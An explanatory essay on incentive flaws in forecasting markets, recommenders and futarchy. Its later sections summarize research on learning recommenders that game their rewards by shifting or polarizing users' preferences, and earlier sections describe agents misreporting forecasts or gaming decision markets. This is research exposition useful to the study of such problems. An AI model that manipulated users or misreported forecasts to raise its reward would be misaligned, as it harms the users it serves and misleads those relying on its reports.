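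Suppose users click an item 6% of the time when it is in the top slot of a page and 1% of the time when it is in the bottom slot. An agent knows both figures, and the website pays it $1 minus the squared error of its forecast. An accurate forecast of an event with probability p has an average squared error of p(1 − p).

| | Top slot | Bottom slot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 6% | 1% |
| Average squared error of an accurate forecast | 0.0564 | 0.0099 |
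| Average pay for accuracy | 94.36 cents | 99.01 cents |
| Average payout of a $1 contract on a click | 6 cents | 1 cent |

The agent earns 4.65 cents more if the item is at the bottom, although users then click it only a sixth as often. It may be able to put the item there by lying. Suppose the website uses the top slot if the agent forecasts a click rate of at least 4% there, and scores only the forecast for the slot it uses. An honest agent reports 6% for the top and 1% for the bottom, so the item goes to the top. If the agent instead reports 3% and 1%, the item goes to the bottom, where the 1% forecast is correct. Nobody can check the false 3%, because the item is never shown in the top slot.

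The problem remains even if the website scores the agent on the whole page. Suppose a duller item would get clicks 2% of the time at the top and 0.3% at the bottom. With the popular item on top, the two squared errors add up to about 0.059 on average. With the duller item on top, they add up to about 0.030. An agent rewarded for accuracy therefore scores better with the duller item on top, even though the page gets fewer clicks. The incentive reverses for actions that most users take. If users accept a suggested spelling 90% of the time when it is prominent and 60% when it is not, the average squared error is 0.09 when it is prominent and 0.24 when it is not, so the agent scores better by making it prominent.

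An agent that holds contracts on a click has the opposite interest from the agent paid for accuracy, because each contract pays 6 cents on average with the item at the top and 1 cent with it at the bottom. Suppose the contracts pay for a click in either slot, and the website uses their price to choose the slot. The agent can buy contracts for about 1 cent each while the item is at the bottom. If its purchases then push the price high enough to move the item to the top, each contract becomes worth 6 cents, and the agent profits without knowing anything about the item that other traders don't.

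Relative pay, which removed the hospital forecaster's reward for predictability, would also help here, because two accurate agents would both earn zero whichever slot the website uses. The version of Microsoft's market in which inaccurate agents pay accurate ones could work this way, provided it compared forecasts for the same item in the same slot. The market would also need to account for slots when calculating the agents' weights. An agent that forecasts only bottom-slot items will have an average squared error near 0.01, while an equally good agent that forecasts top-slot items will have one near 0.06. Using these raw averages would give the first agent more weight because it had chosen easier questions.

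### Misleading headlines, fake accounts and collusion

Agents that write or select headlines can directly change the chance of a click. If a misleading headline raises the chance from 6% to 12%, an agent with 1,000 contracts gains $60 on average, and the new headline costs almost nothing. Profiting from misleading headlines is harder when agents are paid for ratings instead of clicks, because a disappointed reader can give a low rating. In the Southampton trial, users examined and rated every suggestion, but most people on an ordinary website would not. A program that learns from its rewards may discover such tricks, or learn to change what users want, even if nobody intended it to.

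*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) studies a newer version of the problem, in which a user's program chooses among independent content agents by reading the profiles they have written about themselves. Earlier work found that the wording of a profile alone can change which agent a language model selects. When several agents keep revising their profiles to get more exposure, the revisions change which agents users see and how well users are served, even if nobody has instructed the agents to cheat.

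*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) proposes a correction for exaggeration. The user's program records how much each platform has overstated the value of its past items to the user, and subtracts that amount from new claims. If a platform claims a relevance of 0.9 and has typically overstated by 0.2, its item counts as 0.7. The correction depends on items the user has already consumed, so it offers little protection against a new platform or an old one under a new name.

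Fake accounts can also make money for an agent's owner without inflating the number of clicks. Suppose the owner secretly controls some of the users whose clicks the agent forecasts. These fake users click 6% of the time, like everyone else, so click rates look normal, but the agent knows exactly when they will click. An honest rival forecasts 6% and has an average squared error of 0.0564, while the cheating agent has no error. With two agents on relative pay and $1 at stake per display, the cheating agent earns an average of 5.64 cents from the rival each time, or $564 over 10,000 displays. If the market also uses accuracy to set weights, the cheating agent's perfect record gives it more influence over what real users see.

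An owner can also create extra agents. The Microsoft application allows for a subsidized market that pays accurate agents and never fines inaccurate ones. Unless the market checks who owns the agents, a company could submit the same forecast through 100 of them and collect 100 payments. Relative pay would prevent this but not other kinds of collusion. The maker of a competing product could still pay two agents to bury an item together, even though the agents gain nothing from each other by doing so.

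Similar manipulation has occurred on real websites. A side market let people pay for user votes on their articles on the news site Digg. Van Roy and Yan cite a case reported in 2002, in which someone manipulated Amazon's recommendations so that people who viewed a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide also saw a sex manual for gay men. The motive may not have been commercial. Neither site's recommender system paid agents for predictions, so agents with money at stake would have had an additional reason to manipulate the results.

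### Limiting each rater's influence

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarizes a defence that borrows from prediction markets. Many recommenders use other people's ratings to predict whether a user will like an item, so an attacker with many fake accounts can promote a bad item by rating it highly. The defence, called the influence limiter, makes raters earn their influence over each user by improving the predictions made for that user.

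Consider the predictions for one user, Alice. The limiter handles each new rating as follows.

1. The system records its current prediction that Alice will like the item.
2. Someone else rates the item, and the system calculates how far this would normally change the prediction.
3. The limiter reduces the change if the harm it could do exceeds the rater's credit.
4. If Alice later rates the item, the system calculates how much the rater's change reduced or increased the prediction's error.
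5. It adds this amount to the rater's credit or subtracts it.

Suppose the limiter measures harm by squared error and gives each new rater a credit of 0.1. The current prediction is a 50% chance that Alice will like an item, and a new rater's high rating would normally raise it to 80%. If Alice then disliked the item, the squared error would be 0.64 instead of 0.25, a potential harm of 0.39. This exceeds the rater's credit, so the limiter raises the prediction only to 59%, where the potential harm is 0.1. If Alice likes the item, the error falls by 0.08 and the rater's credit rises to 0.18. The rater can then move the prediction to 66% on the next similar item and to 75% on the one after that. If Alice likes both, the fourth rating has its full effect. If she had disliked the first item, the rater's credit would have fallen to zero, and in this simplified version the rater would have lost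 all influence over her recommendations.

Raters can't do more harm than the good they have already done plus their starting credit. Resnick and Sami proved that this bound holds under mild technical assumptions, whatever the order of the ratings and however few of the raters are honest. An operator who expects at most n fake accounts and will tolerate total harm of c gives each new account a credit of c/n. The starting credit of 0.1 would suit up to 10 fake accounts and a total harm of 1. Raters who want the most influence should rate honestly. Because Alice's own ratings determine who has influence over her recommendations, fake users who praise each other's taste gain no credit with her.

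This resembles Hanson's market scoring rule, which pays each trader for how much they improve the previous forecast, except that the reward here is influence instead of money. As is usual with budgets, an attacker can earn credit on items that don't matter to them and use it on one that does. A bookseller could give Alice good advice for a year and then promote one bad book. The net harm to her predictions would stay within the bound, but the profit from that book might still justify the effort.

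The limiter also wastes useful information, because it holds back honest newcomers until they have earned enough credit. Resnick and Sami proved that the amount lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). If c is 1, preparing for 1,000 fake accounts instead of 10 triples this maximum. They also proved that the worst-case loss of any equally robust system must grow at the same rate, because some random guessers will look well informed. If a million fake accounts guess at random whether Alice will like each of 20 items, about one will be right every time. To be safe against an unlimited number of fake accounts, a system would therefore have to ignore everyone.

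The limiter counts only the immediate change that a rating makes to the prediction. An attacker might submit a rating that does little harm at first but distorts how the system uses later ratings. Resnick and Sami considered this a greater danger in recommenders than in markets, because an attacker who knows the recommender's algorithm can predict how it will respond. They left this problem open, along with how to combine evidence from several users safely. They supported the limiter with proofs rather than a trial with real attackers.

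*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, avoids the worst case by assuming that a few very active honest users vote for a large share of the good stories, as they do on sites such as Digg. The system uses this pattern to identify voters who have helped a particular user before. Once a user has enough help from trusted voters, the system stops raising its trust in any voter, so fake accounts can't build up trust by voting for stories that were going to succeed anyway. The number of bad recommendations still grows with the number of fake voters, but only logarithmically.

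Yu and colleagues built the software and tested it against simulated attacks on a year of Digg data. With 10 billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest voters per story, about 12% of recommendations were bad. This fell to 6% for people who had used the system for a day before the attack and 4% for those who had used it for a month. The results apply to items that are either good or bad for a given user, not to star ratings, and the researchers did not deploy the software on Digg.

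### Paying for a moderator's verdict

A website can also reward agents for predicting a trusted judge's verdict instead of paying them based on user actions. Clicks are easier to manipulate than the verdict of a moderator who reads carefully. Nobody has time to judge every post, so the moderator judges a small random sample.

Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* suggests scaling up the rewards to make up for the small sample, as with an oracle scored only on rare erasures. If a sponsor evaluates 1% of the edits to a Wikipedia article, chosen at random, and pays 100 times the value of each, an edit worth 20 cents has a 1% chance of earning $20. But 99 out of 100 useful edits earn nothing, which may discourage people who dislike risk.

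Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed using the sample to train a machine-learning model. A moderator judges a limited number of comments, other users vote as usual, and the model learns to predict the moderator's verdict from their votes. The website then uses the predictions for all the other comments. Voters aren't paid, but they have more influence if their votes help to predict the moderator's decisions. This resembles the influence limiter, with the moderator in Alice's place.

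An attacker could train the model to make mistakes. One reader discussing the proposal imagined an attacker using two fake accounts to vote on comments that the moderator is sure to hide, which the attacker either finds or writes. The first account always votes for these comments and the second always votes against them, until the model learns that this pair of votes means "hide". The attacker can then hide a good comment by voting on it in the same way. Honest votes and further checks by the moderator may correct the error, but an attacker who posts enough low-quality comments can exhaust the people who would otherwise vote on them. Charging for new accounts would make the attack more expensive.

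Ought describes a related problem with using a model to predict rewards for work nobody has evaluated. If long comments tend to receive good evaluations, the model will predict high rewards for long comments, and people will write long comments that are not good. Random checks provide new data for correcting the model, but contributors can change their behaviour again.

In *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested betting on the verdict instead. An upvote or a downvote on a post is a bet at even odds on what a moderator called Doug would decide. If users stake 40 units of cryptocurrency on approval and 30 on rejection, only three quarters of each approval stake is at risk, so that the two sides match. Doug reviews a small sample of posts a day or two later. In the meantime, apps can hide any post with more money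 against it than for it. The winners take the losers' stakes on the reviewed posts, and bets on the other posts are refunded. Buterin recommended the scheme only for obvious spam and scams, because on matters of taste a website should ask for people's own opinions rather than their guesses about Doug's.

The incentive may be very small. Buterin supposed that Doug might have time to review fewer than one post in 10,000. If Doug chose posts at random at that rate, someone who correctly bet $10 against a scam, with the stake fully matched, would gain a tenth of a cent on average. The scammer who bet $10 the other way would lose the same amount on average, a low price for keeping the scam visible. Buterin also suggested choosing posts in proportion to the money bet on them, which would make posts with large bets more likely to be reviewed.

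One reader of the 2018 post asked why anybody would bet in favor of obvious spam, since without such bets those who bet against it win nothing. Buterin replied that spammers would do so to keep their posts visible, and that their losses would pay everyone else. Some spam must therefore succeed, because otherwise spammers would stop betting and nobody would have a reason to look for it. The same reader asked whether spammers could profit by betting against their own posts. They could, but only if someone else had bet in favor. Even odds also give people no reason to bet early, when a warning is most useful. Buterin suggested switching to an automated market maker once enough money had been bet, and one reader had built a prototype that gave earlier bets more weight.

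Buterin had already warned in the original proposal that Doug could bet on a post and then decide the verdict. He suggested replacing Doug with a DAO, an organisation whose members decide by votes recorded on a blockchain, because a large group would find it harder to cheat in secret. This reduces the risk of insider betting, but someone with a large enough stake could still bribe or lobby the voters. Choosing the sample only after betting closes would help, since the briber would not know which verdicts to buy.

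People built several small versions. One reader ran an experiment on r/ethtrader, a Reddit forum, where the system removed a post if the market had been against it for an hour. The main problem this reader foresaw was that most bets against spam would go unopposed, so whoever opened the market would pay the transaction fees and win nothing. Buterin suggested signed offers to bet 50 cents, which would incur a fee only if someone accepted them. In another prototype, the moderator decided only after users had challenged the result several times, doubling the stake each time. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Merging DAOs and Prediction Markets to Support Creators* (2026) reports that Buterin has since proposed a different combination of DAOs and prediction markets to reward creators.

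One tool inspired by the 2018 post again relies on counts of users' reactions. It lets members of a DAO share a Twitter account, suggest posts, and bet on how many likes each would receive. The tool ranks the suggestions by the number of likes members expect. Elected moderators still enforce the account's rules, but the outcome of each bet depends on the number of likes, so a member who has bet on a high number can profit by buying likes.

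## Decision markets, where the price chooses which bets count

A hospital can use forecasts to pick the treatment with the best expected outcome, and a website can use them to pick the item with the highest expected click rate. In a decision market, prices serve as the forecasts. The organiser opens a separate market for each option, carries out the option with the best price, and cancels and refunds all bets on the others.

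*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who must hire one of two developers and wants the project finished on time. Contracts in one market pay $1 if developer A is hired and finishes on time, and contracts in the other pay $1 if developer B is hired and finishes on time. If A's contracts trade at 60 cents and B's at 30 cents, the manager hires A and refunds everyone who traded on B.

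In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Robin Hanson recalls proposing such markets in 1999 and soon beginning to call their use in government "futarchy". Under futarchy, citizens would still vote on what they want, including how to measure national welfare. Traders would bet on how each policy would affect that measure, and the government would adopt the policies with the best prices. Hanson's early slides, *Conditional Markets*, suggested comparing expected war deaths with and without a US troop movement, and a company's expected share price with and without its chief executive.

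### How a trader profits from the worse option

Suppose both prices are in the hands of one last trader, who knows that A has a 60% chance of finishing on time and B a 50% chance. A's price of 60 cents is correct, but B's price of 30 cents is too low. The market uses the logarithmic rule, so correcting B's price to 50 cents is worth, on average,

b[0.5 ln(0.50/0.30) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.70)] ≈ 0.087b,

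or $8.72 if b is $100. But the trader receives this only if the manager hires B. If she corrects B's price and leaves A's alone, the manager hires A and cancels her trade. She does better by also pushing A's price below 50 cents.

| Last trader's reports | Price of A | Price of B | Developer hired | Trader's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects B only | 60 cents | 50 cents | A | $0 |
| Corrects B and understates A | 45 cents | 50 cents | B | $8.72 |

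She loses nothing by understating A, because the manager cancels the trades on A. The company pays her for the advice and hires the worse developer. She is not B's friend and has no other stake in the decision, so a rule against outside interests would not stop her.

Othman and Sandholm first analysed this incentive in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker always picks the best-looking option, no scoring rule can guarantee that honesty is each trader's most profitable strategy. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example. A market puts the chance of profit at two thirds for solar energy and two fifths for wind, but an expert knows that the true chance for solar is only one third. If she says so, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in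 solar and she earns a reward for warning that solar was a poor investment.

The trick is riskier for anyone who trades earlier. If a later trader restores A's price to 60 cents, the manager hires A, and whoever pushed the price down to 45 cents loses $4.52 on average. The later trader gains the same amount, so until the market closes, other traders have an incentive to undo the manipulation.

A program can also learn to misreport by trial and error. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated a single learning agent that made forecasts for a decision maker who always took the option with the highest forecast. Depending on its initial settings, the agent learned either to report accurately or to understate some options.

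### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues found a way to restore the incentive to report honestly. The manager gives every option some chance of being chosen, draws one at random using those chances, and divides all payments by the chance of the option drawn. If option a has chance d and the ordinary payment would be s, the trader receives s/d with probability d, which averages to s whatever d is.

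Suppose the higher-priced developer gets the job with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. If a trader corrects only B's price, her trade will usually be cancelled, but the manager multiplies her payment by 20 if B gets the job, so her average gain is still $8.72. If she also pushes A's price down to 45 cents, B will probably get the job, but the multiplier for B falls to about 1.05, so her average gain from correcting B's price stays the same. The false price for A costs her $4.52 on average, because A still has a 5% chance of getting the job and a multiplier of 20. Her average gain is therefore $4.20, compared with $8.72 if she only corrects B's price.

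Chen and colleagues compare the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to mark, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked, and more weight to those less likely to be marked.

The random draw is needed to give every trader a strict incentive for honesty. Suppose two traders disagree only about an option that has no chance of being selected. Any given report would earn both of them the same amount on average, so no payment formula could make each prefer to report her own belief. Chen and colleagues proved that this problem arises under every decision rule, including random ones, that ever gives an option zero probability.

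### The price of honesty

Small probabilities make the traders' payments very uneven. The trader who corrects B's price from 30 to 50 cents gains the same amount on average in every row below.

| Chance that B gets the job | Payment if B is hired and succeeds | Payment if B is hired and fails | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $51 | −$34 | $42 |
| 5% | $1,022 | −$673 | $193 |
| 1% | $5,108 | −$3,365 | $432 |

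With a 5% chance, she must be able to cover a loss of $673 for an average gain of less than $9. The theory assumes she cares only about the average, but many people would decline such a bet.

The organiser also risks large losses. If the opening prices were 60 and 30 cents and the company has $1,000 to pay traders, it must keep B's chance of being chosen above about 5.1%, or it could owe more than it has. As the smallest chance approaches zero, the worst possible loss grows without limit. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that transfers this risk to a third party.

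Deliberately choosing the worse option also does some harm. Hiring B 5% of the time lowers the project's chance of success only from 60% to 59.5%, but the harm would be much greater if one option were a dangerous medical treatment.

The manager's promise to follow the draw is also hard to believe. If the draw selects B when everyone can see that A is the better choice, the manager has a strong reason to ignore it. Chen and colleagues, who devised the remedy, wrote that hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible behavior". If traders expect the manager to break the promise, they also expect no payment for trades on B, so they have no incentive to be honest about it. The manager does not need to fix the exact chances in advance, but traders must believe that every option will have some chance of being chosen.

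Some alternatives avoid the lottery. The 2014 article shows that a manager can often get an honest recommendation from a single expert by paying according to the result, much like the hospital's bonus for each survivor. But the manager then gets only one person's recommendation, not a market's combined forecasts for both developers. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes having people forecast a related quantity, or proxy, and using those forecasts to pick an action. The quality of the decision then depends on how closely the proxy tracks the result that matters.

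### A decision market for scientific replications

A random choice is easier to accept when a poor choice does little harm. Scientists cannot repeat every published study, so they might use a market to decide which ones to repeat. But if traders can guess which studies will be repeated, they will concentrate on those and neglect the rest. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposed giving every study some chance of being repeated, such as a flat 5%, and scaling up the payments accordingly.

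Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used a version of this in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They gave 162 social scientists the equivalent of $50 each to trade on whether the main findings of 41 online experiments would replicate. The researchers promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the other 17. Each of those 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of being drawn, so the scaling rule multiplies payments on them by 8.5.

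The researchers kept their promise. Ten of the 12 high-priced studies replicated, against 4 of the 12 low-priced ones, so the prices contained information about which findings would replicate. But the promise was easy to keep, because even an unneeded replication produces knowledge for the money spent. Choosing a study to replicate also couldn't change whether its finding was true, whereas a manager's choice of developer determines who does the work.

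### The feed that never tests its low forecasts

A feed that shows only the items with the best forecasts works like a decision market. Each item is an option, its forecast click rate is the price, and a forecast for an item that nobody sees is like a cancelled bet. As with the song that the system stopped offering to listeners, a forecast that is too low may never be corrected, even if everyone is honest. If outside agents supply the forecasts, they also have the last trader's incentive to lower the forecast for a rival item.

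Random exploration, in which the system sometimes shows items regardless of their forecasts, has the same function as the manager's lottery. Suppose a feed can show video A or video B. 6% of viewers click A, and 8% would click B, but the forecast for B is only 3%. Out of 100,000 occasions, the system shows A 95,000 times and B 5,000 times.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 95,000 | 5,000 |
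| Clicks | 5,700 | 400 |
| Clicks divided by the chance of display | 6,000 | 8,000 |

Dividing each count by the chance of display, as Chen and colleagues do with payments, shows that B is better, even though the raw counts make A look 14 times as popular. If B's true click rate had been 2%, the website would have lost 200 clicks by running the experiment.

Most websites can commit to this more easily than a manager can commit to hiring the slower developer. One dull video does little harm, and the website can use what it learns on the next visitor. The 2022 simulations model a decision market as this kind of repeated choice, which computer scientists call a contextual bandit problem. The system sees some facts about each case, picks an option and observes only that option's result.

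Exploration requires more random displays as the number of items grows. If a website with a million videos devotes 5% of 100 million displays to random ones, each video gets about five. A video with an 8% click rate would then have a 66% chance of getting no clicks. Exploration also corrects only the errors that come from not showing an item. If an agent has written a misleading headline or hired people to click, the click rate measured from random displays will still be inflated.

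### Do conditional prices measure causes?

Even if every trader is honest, the prices in a decision market may reflect what a decision reveals as well as what it causes. Suppose traders think a company would do slightly better under a new chief executive, but have heard that the chair of the board may hate the current one enough to wreck the company out of spite. If the chair fires the chief executive, the rumour is probably true, and the share price may fall for that reason. Traders will therefore bid a low price in the market that counts only if the firing happens, although the firing itself would help.

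This example comes from *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, which started a long dispute in 2025. Dynomight argued that conditional prices show what traders would expect if they learned that an option had been chosen, which can differ from what choosing it would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the same objection in 2015, and Hanson's slides had already listed it as "decision selection bias".

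Letting market prices make the decision does not necessarily solve the problem. Dynomight imagined two coins and a market on whether each would land heads. The coin with the higher price would be flipped, and bets on the other would be cancelled. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders may pay more for B. If B turns out to be the heads coin, its buyers will win. If somebody discovers before the market closes that B always lands tails, its price will fall below A's, so A will be flipped and B's buyers will get their money back.

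Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this market and announced that B's type would be revealed 24 hours before the close. B's price rose to about 90%, which confirmed that an early price can mislead anyone who reads it as the coin's chance of heads. The final decision would still have been sound, because by then everyone knew which kind of coin B was. Flipping B if it is the heads coin and A otherwise gives heads 84% of the time, which is better than committing to either coin at the start.

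Dynomight then described a harder case. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that B's nature is revealed. Let h be the chance that B is the heads coin. Before either event, the fair price U of a contract on B satisfies

U = ½h + ½[h + (1 − h)U], so U = 2h/(1 + h).

With h at 59%, B's price is 74 cents, and if the market closes early, the organiser flips the wrong coin. In Dynomight's example that coin is only one percentage point worse, but the formula allows larger errors. With h at 45%, B's price is still 62 cents, so B is priced above a coin that is 15 points better.

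Hanson accepted that prices in both cases were badly biased but considered the flaw avoidable. The bias arises only when new information appears after traders set the price and before the decision. To avoid it, an organiser can announce when it will decide just beforehand, let people with inside information trade, and use the prices from a short period right before the decision. If the right moment is uncertain, the organiser can hold a market at each possible moment with the options of coin A, coin B, or waiting. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also uses calculations for a company deciding whether to keep its chief executive to argue that the bias seldom changes the advice.

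That post also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise approve. This does less harm than randomly adopting bad changes, and Hanson expects it to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader asked whether the bets would have to count only when the decision was random. The concern is justified, because if the market would normally approve half of all proposals, random rejections would make up only about 5% of all rejections. Ordinary rejections, and any bias in them, would still mostly determine the price unless the organiser gave the random ones extra weight.

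Dynomight also proved that no payment formula can make people always bid their true beliefs if the organiser cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. As in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, this is because two people who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases expect the same payments.

One commenter replied that this does not show the market will choose badly. A trader can safely overpay for an option that is unlikely to be chosen, because she expects a refund. But once her purchase would cause the organiser to choose that option, she has to consider what it is worth. On this view, prices for options that will probably lose are unreliable, but the winner may still be the best option. The argument works when traders know that no news will arrive before the decision. But in the case with random closing times, they pay 74 cents for coin B even though it is leading,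 because they may still get a refund.

The Manifold newsletter *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* compared the coin market to gerrymandering, a real defect that careful design can limit. It also reported a second test, in which a decision market chose moves in rock paper scissors against a Manifold user and won 4–3. Random play would win such a match half the time, so the result is little evidence for or against futarchy. The newsletter also raised a more practical objection: traders can earn interest elsewhere, so they have little reason to correct a price if there is a good chance that the organiser will cancel the bet and return their money months later.

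Dynomight still favours running more conditional markets, as long as people treat their prices like any other observed correlation. Hanson's conditions are reasonable for a company that can announce a decision and make it within the hour, but harder for a government to meet, because officials may keep learning and bargaining until the last moment.

### Futarchy with real money

Most organisations that have tried futarchy run on blockchains. MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has used it since 2023. For each proposal, people trade its token in two markets, one that counts if the proposal passes and one that counts if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is sufficiently higher in the first market. In 2025 Optimism, another blockchain project, let forecasters choose some of its grant recipients. The grants were real, but the forecasters traded with play money, so the trial is weaker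 evidence of how people behave when they can lose real money.

Anyone who stands to gain from a proposal has a reason to raise its "pass" price. Suppose an organisation adopts a proposal when its "pass" price is above its "fail" price, and a contractor asks for $50,000 for useless work. If the contractor can keep the "pass" price higher at an expected trading loss of $20,000, the contractor's expected profit is $30,000. Other traders can profit by selling to the contractor, but only if they notice the proposal and have enough money to push the price back down. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several attacks in which a proposer raises the "pass" price without adding matching value, and concludes that robust systems of this kind still need human reviewers.

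People also have to decide what the market will measure and when it will close. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that a handful of people may settle these details even when the members have voted to use a market. Brown and McCormick spent late 2025 developing a market-based system for group decisions, but found that it still had no principled way to turn prices into decisions.

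## Recommenders that learn to change their users, in simulation

A trader who pushes down the price of the better developer knows why this is profitable, whereas a recommender system may arrive at a similar strategy by trial and error, because training strengthens whatever behaviour has earned reward. Three early studies, published between 2020 and 2023, used simulations to find out when this happens. In a simulation, unlike on a real website, researchers can look up what each user wants and check whether it has changed.

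### Better predictions or more predictable users

Suppose a news site rewards its recommender for predicting clicks accurately. Half the readers choose sport 95% of the time, and the other half choose between sport and politics at random. The best possible predictions are right 72.5% of the time. If the undecided readers leave, or become as keen on sport as the others, accuracy rises to 95%, although the recommender has learned nothing new.

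*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's users or inputs caused by the system's own outputs. The outputs may change who uses a site, as when inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. They may also change what a given reader wants, since people who see a false story repeatedly tend to find it more believable. Some shifts are welcome. A collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake, which changes the data it later receives.

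A learning program has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the program would not learn to do the behaviour more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had. Otherwise they call it revealed, although a weak program may still fail to act on it.

Short-sighted training usually hides the incentive to change users. After each click, it reduces the program's error on that click without accounting for the effect on later readers. An engineer may unknowingly rely on this, and may then reveal the incentive by changing the training method.

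### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that any program should act on the incentive once it is revealed. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero, so the most accurate forecast for each is zero. But whenever the program forecasts more than 0.5 for B, A will be zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always forecasting just over 0.5 for B lowers this to about 1.25, all of it from B. The newspaper forecaster who reported 0% made a similar trade, accepting some inaccuracy in return for a more predictable event.

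The other test is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last round | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always adds ½ to the current round's reward but subtracts 1 from the next round's. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set their programs to count only the current reward, so a program that works as intended should defect. Cooperation is a warning sign because it means training has begun to favour actions for their effect on later rounds.

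Programs with ordinary short-sighted training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among many learners. Their main version, population-based training, runs the learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often failed, even though the rewards had not changed.

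The outer loop reveals the incentive because it ranks learners by scores that their own earlier moves have affected. A learner that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it scores about 0, while one that usually defects scores about −½. Copying the better scorers therefore spreads cooperation, even though no learner counts future rewards. A company's engineers might create the same effect without such a program by keeping whichever version of a recommender has the most active users after several months.

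A similar correlation can mislead a program that has no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard training method, estimates the value of each action from past rewards. A program that mostly repeats its last move will have tried cooperating mainly after cooperating, which makes cooperation look more rewarding than it is. In 10 of 30 runs, the program went on cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the researchers gave it a particular starting point, and without it the program always learned to defect.

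As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves its own rank. Swapping corrected all the Q-learning runs. It also reduced the other failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, except that a population of ten learners with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

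### A simulated news site

The team also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network predicts what they will click and puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return, and their interest in its subject always grows a little. These rules guarantee that the readers will change, so the experiment tested whether an outer loop that selects for accuracy would make them change more.

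Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, the outer loop made predictions improve faster, but it also made the audience change faster and moved readers' interests further from where they began. A single type of reader usually came to dominate the audience within a few hundred steps. Compared with equally accurate learners without the outer loop, learners with it caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly capable learners can exploit the incentive.

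Context swapping did not help here. Each copy of the site soon had a different audience, so what a learner had discovered on one copy could be wrong on the next. The same problem might arise if a company rotated recommenders among real groups of users.

### User tampering

Some designers train recommenders with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to maximize its total reward over a sequence of actions. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to adopt this method. They define user tampering as a recommender changing its users' preferences to get more reward.

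To make this precise, they used causal influence diagrams, which represent decisions, uncertain quantities and rewards as shapes, with arrows showing what affects what. In the simplest diagram of a recommender, an arrow runs from each recommendation to the record of the user's clicks, and another runs from that record to the reward. This diagram leaves out the user's interests, which can differ between users with the same record. Suppose Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a shape for each user's hidden interests, with an arrow to later clicks. It also needs an arrow from recommendations to interests, because what people read can affect what they care about.

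These arrows form a path from a recommendation, through the user's interests and later clicks, to the reward. User tampering is learnable if changing the user's interests in this way would raise the expected reward. A program that could learn to tamper may not have done so. It exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect interests.

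Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each time the feed shows partisan users an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises, up to 75%.

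Suppose one right-wing article raises this user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40% to 44%. Showing it instead of a left-wing article loses an average of 0.3 clicks. Each later left-wing recommendation then gets an average of 0.04 more clicks, so the total increases if at least eight of them follow. To maximize total clicks, a recommender should therefore polarize users early so that they click more later.

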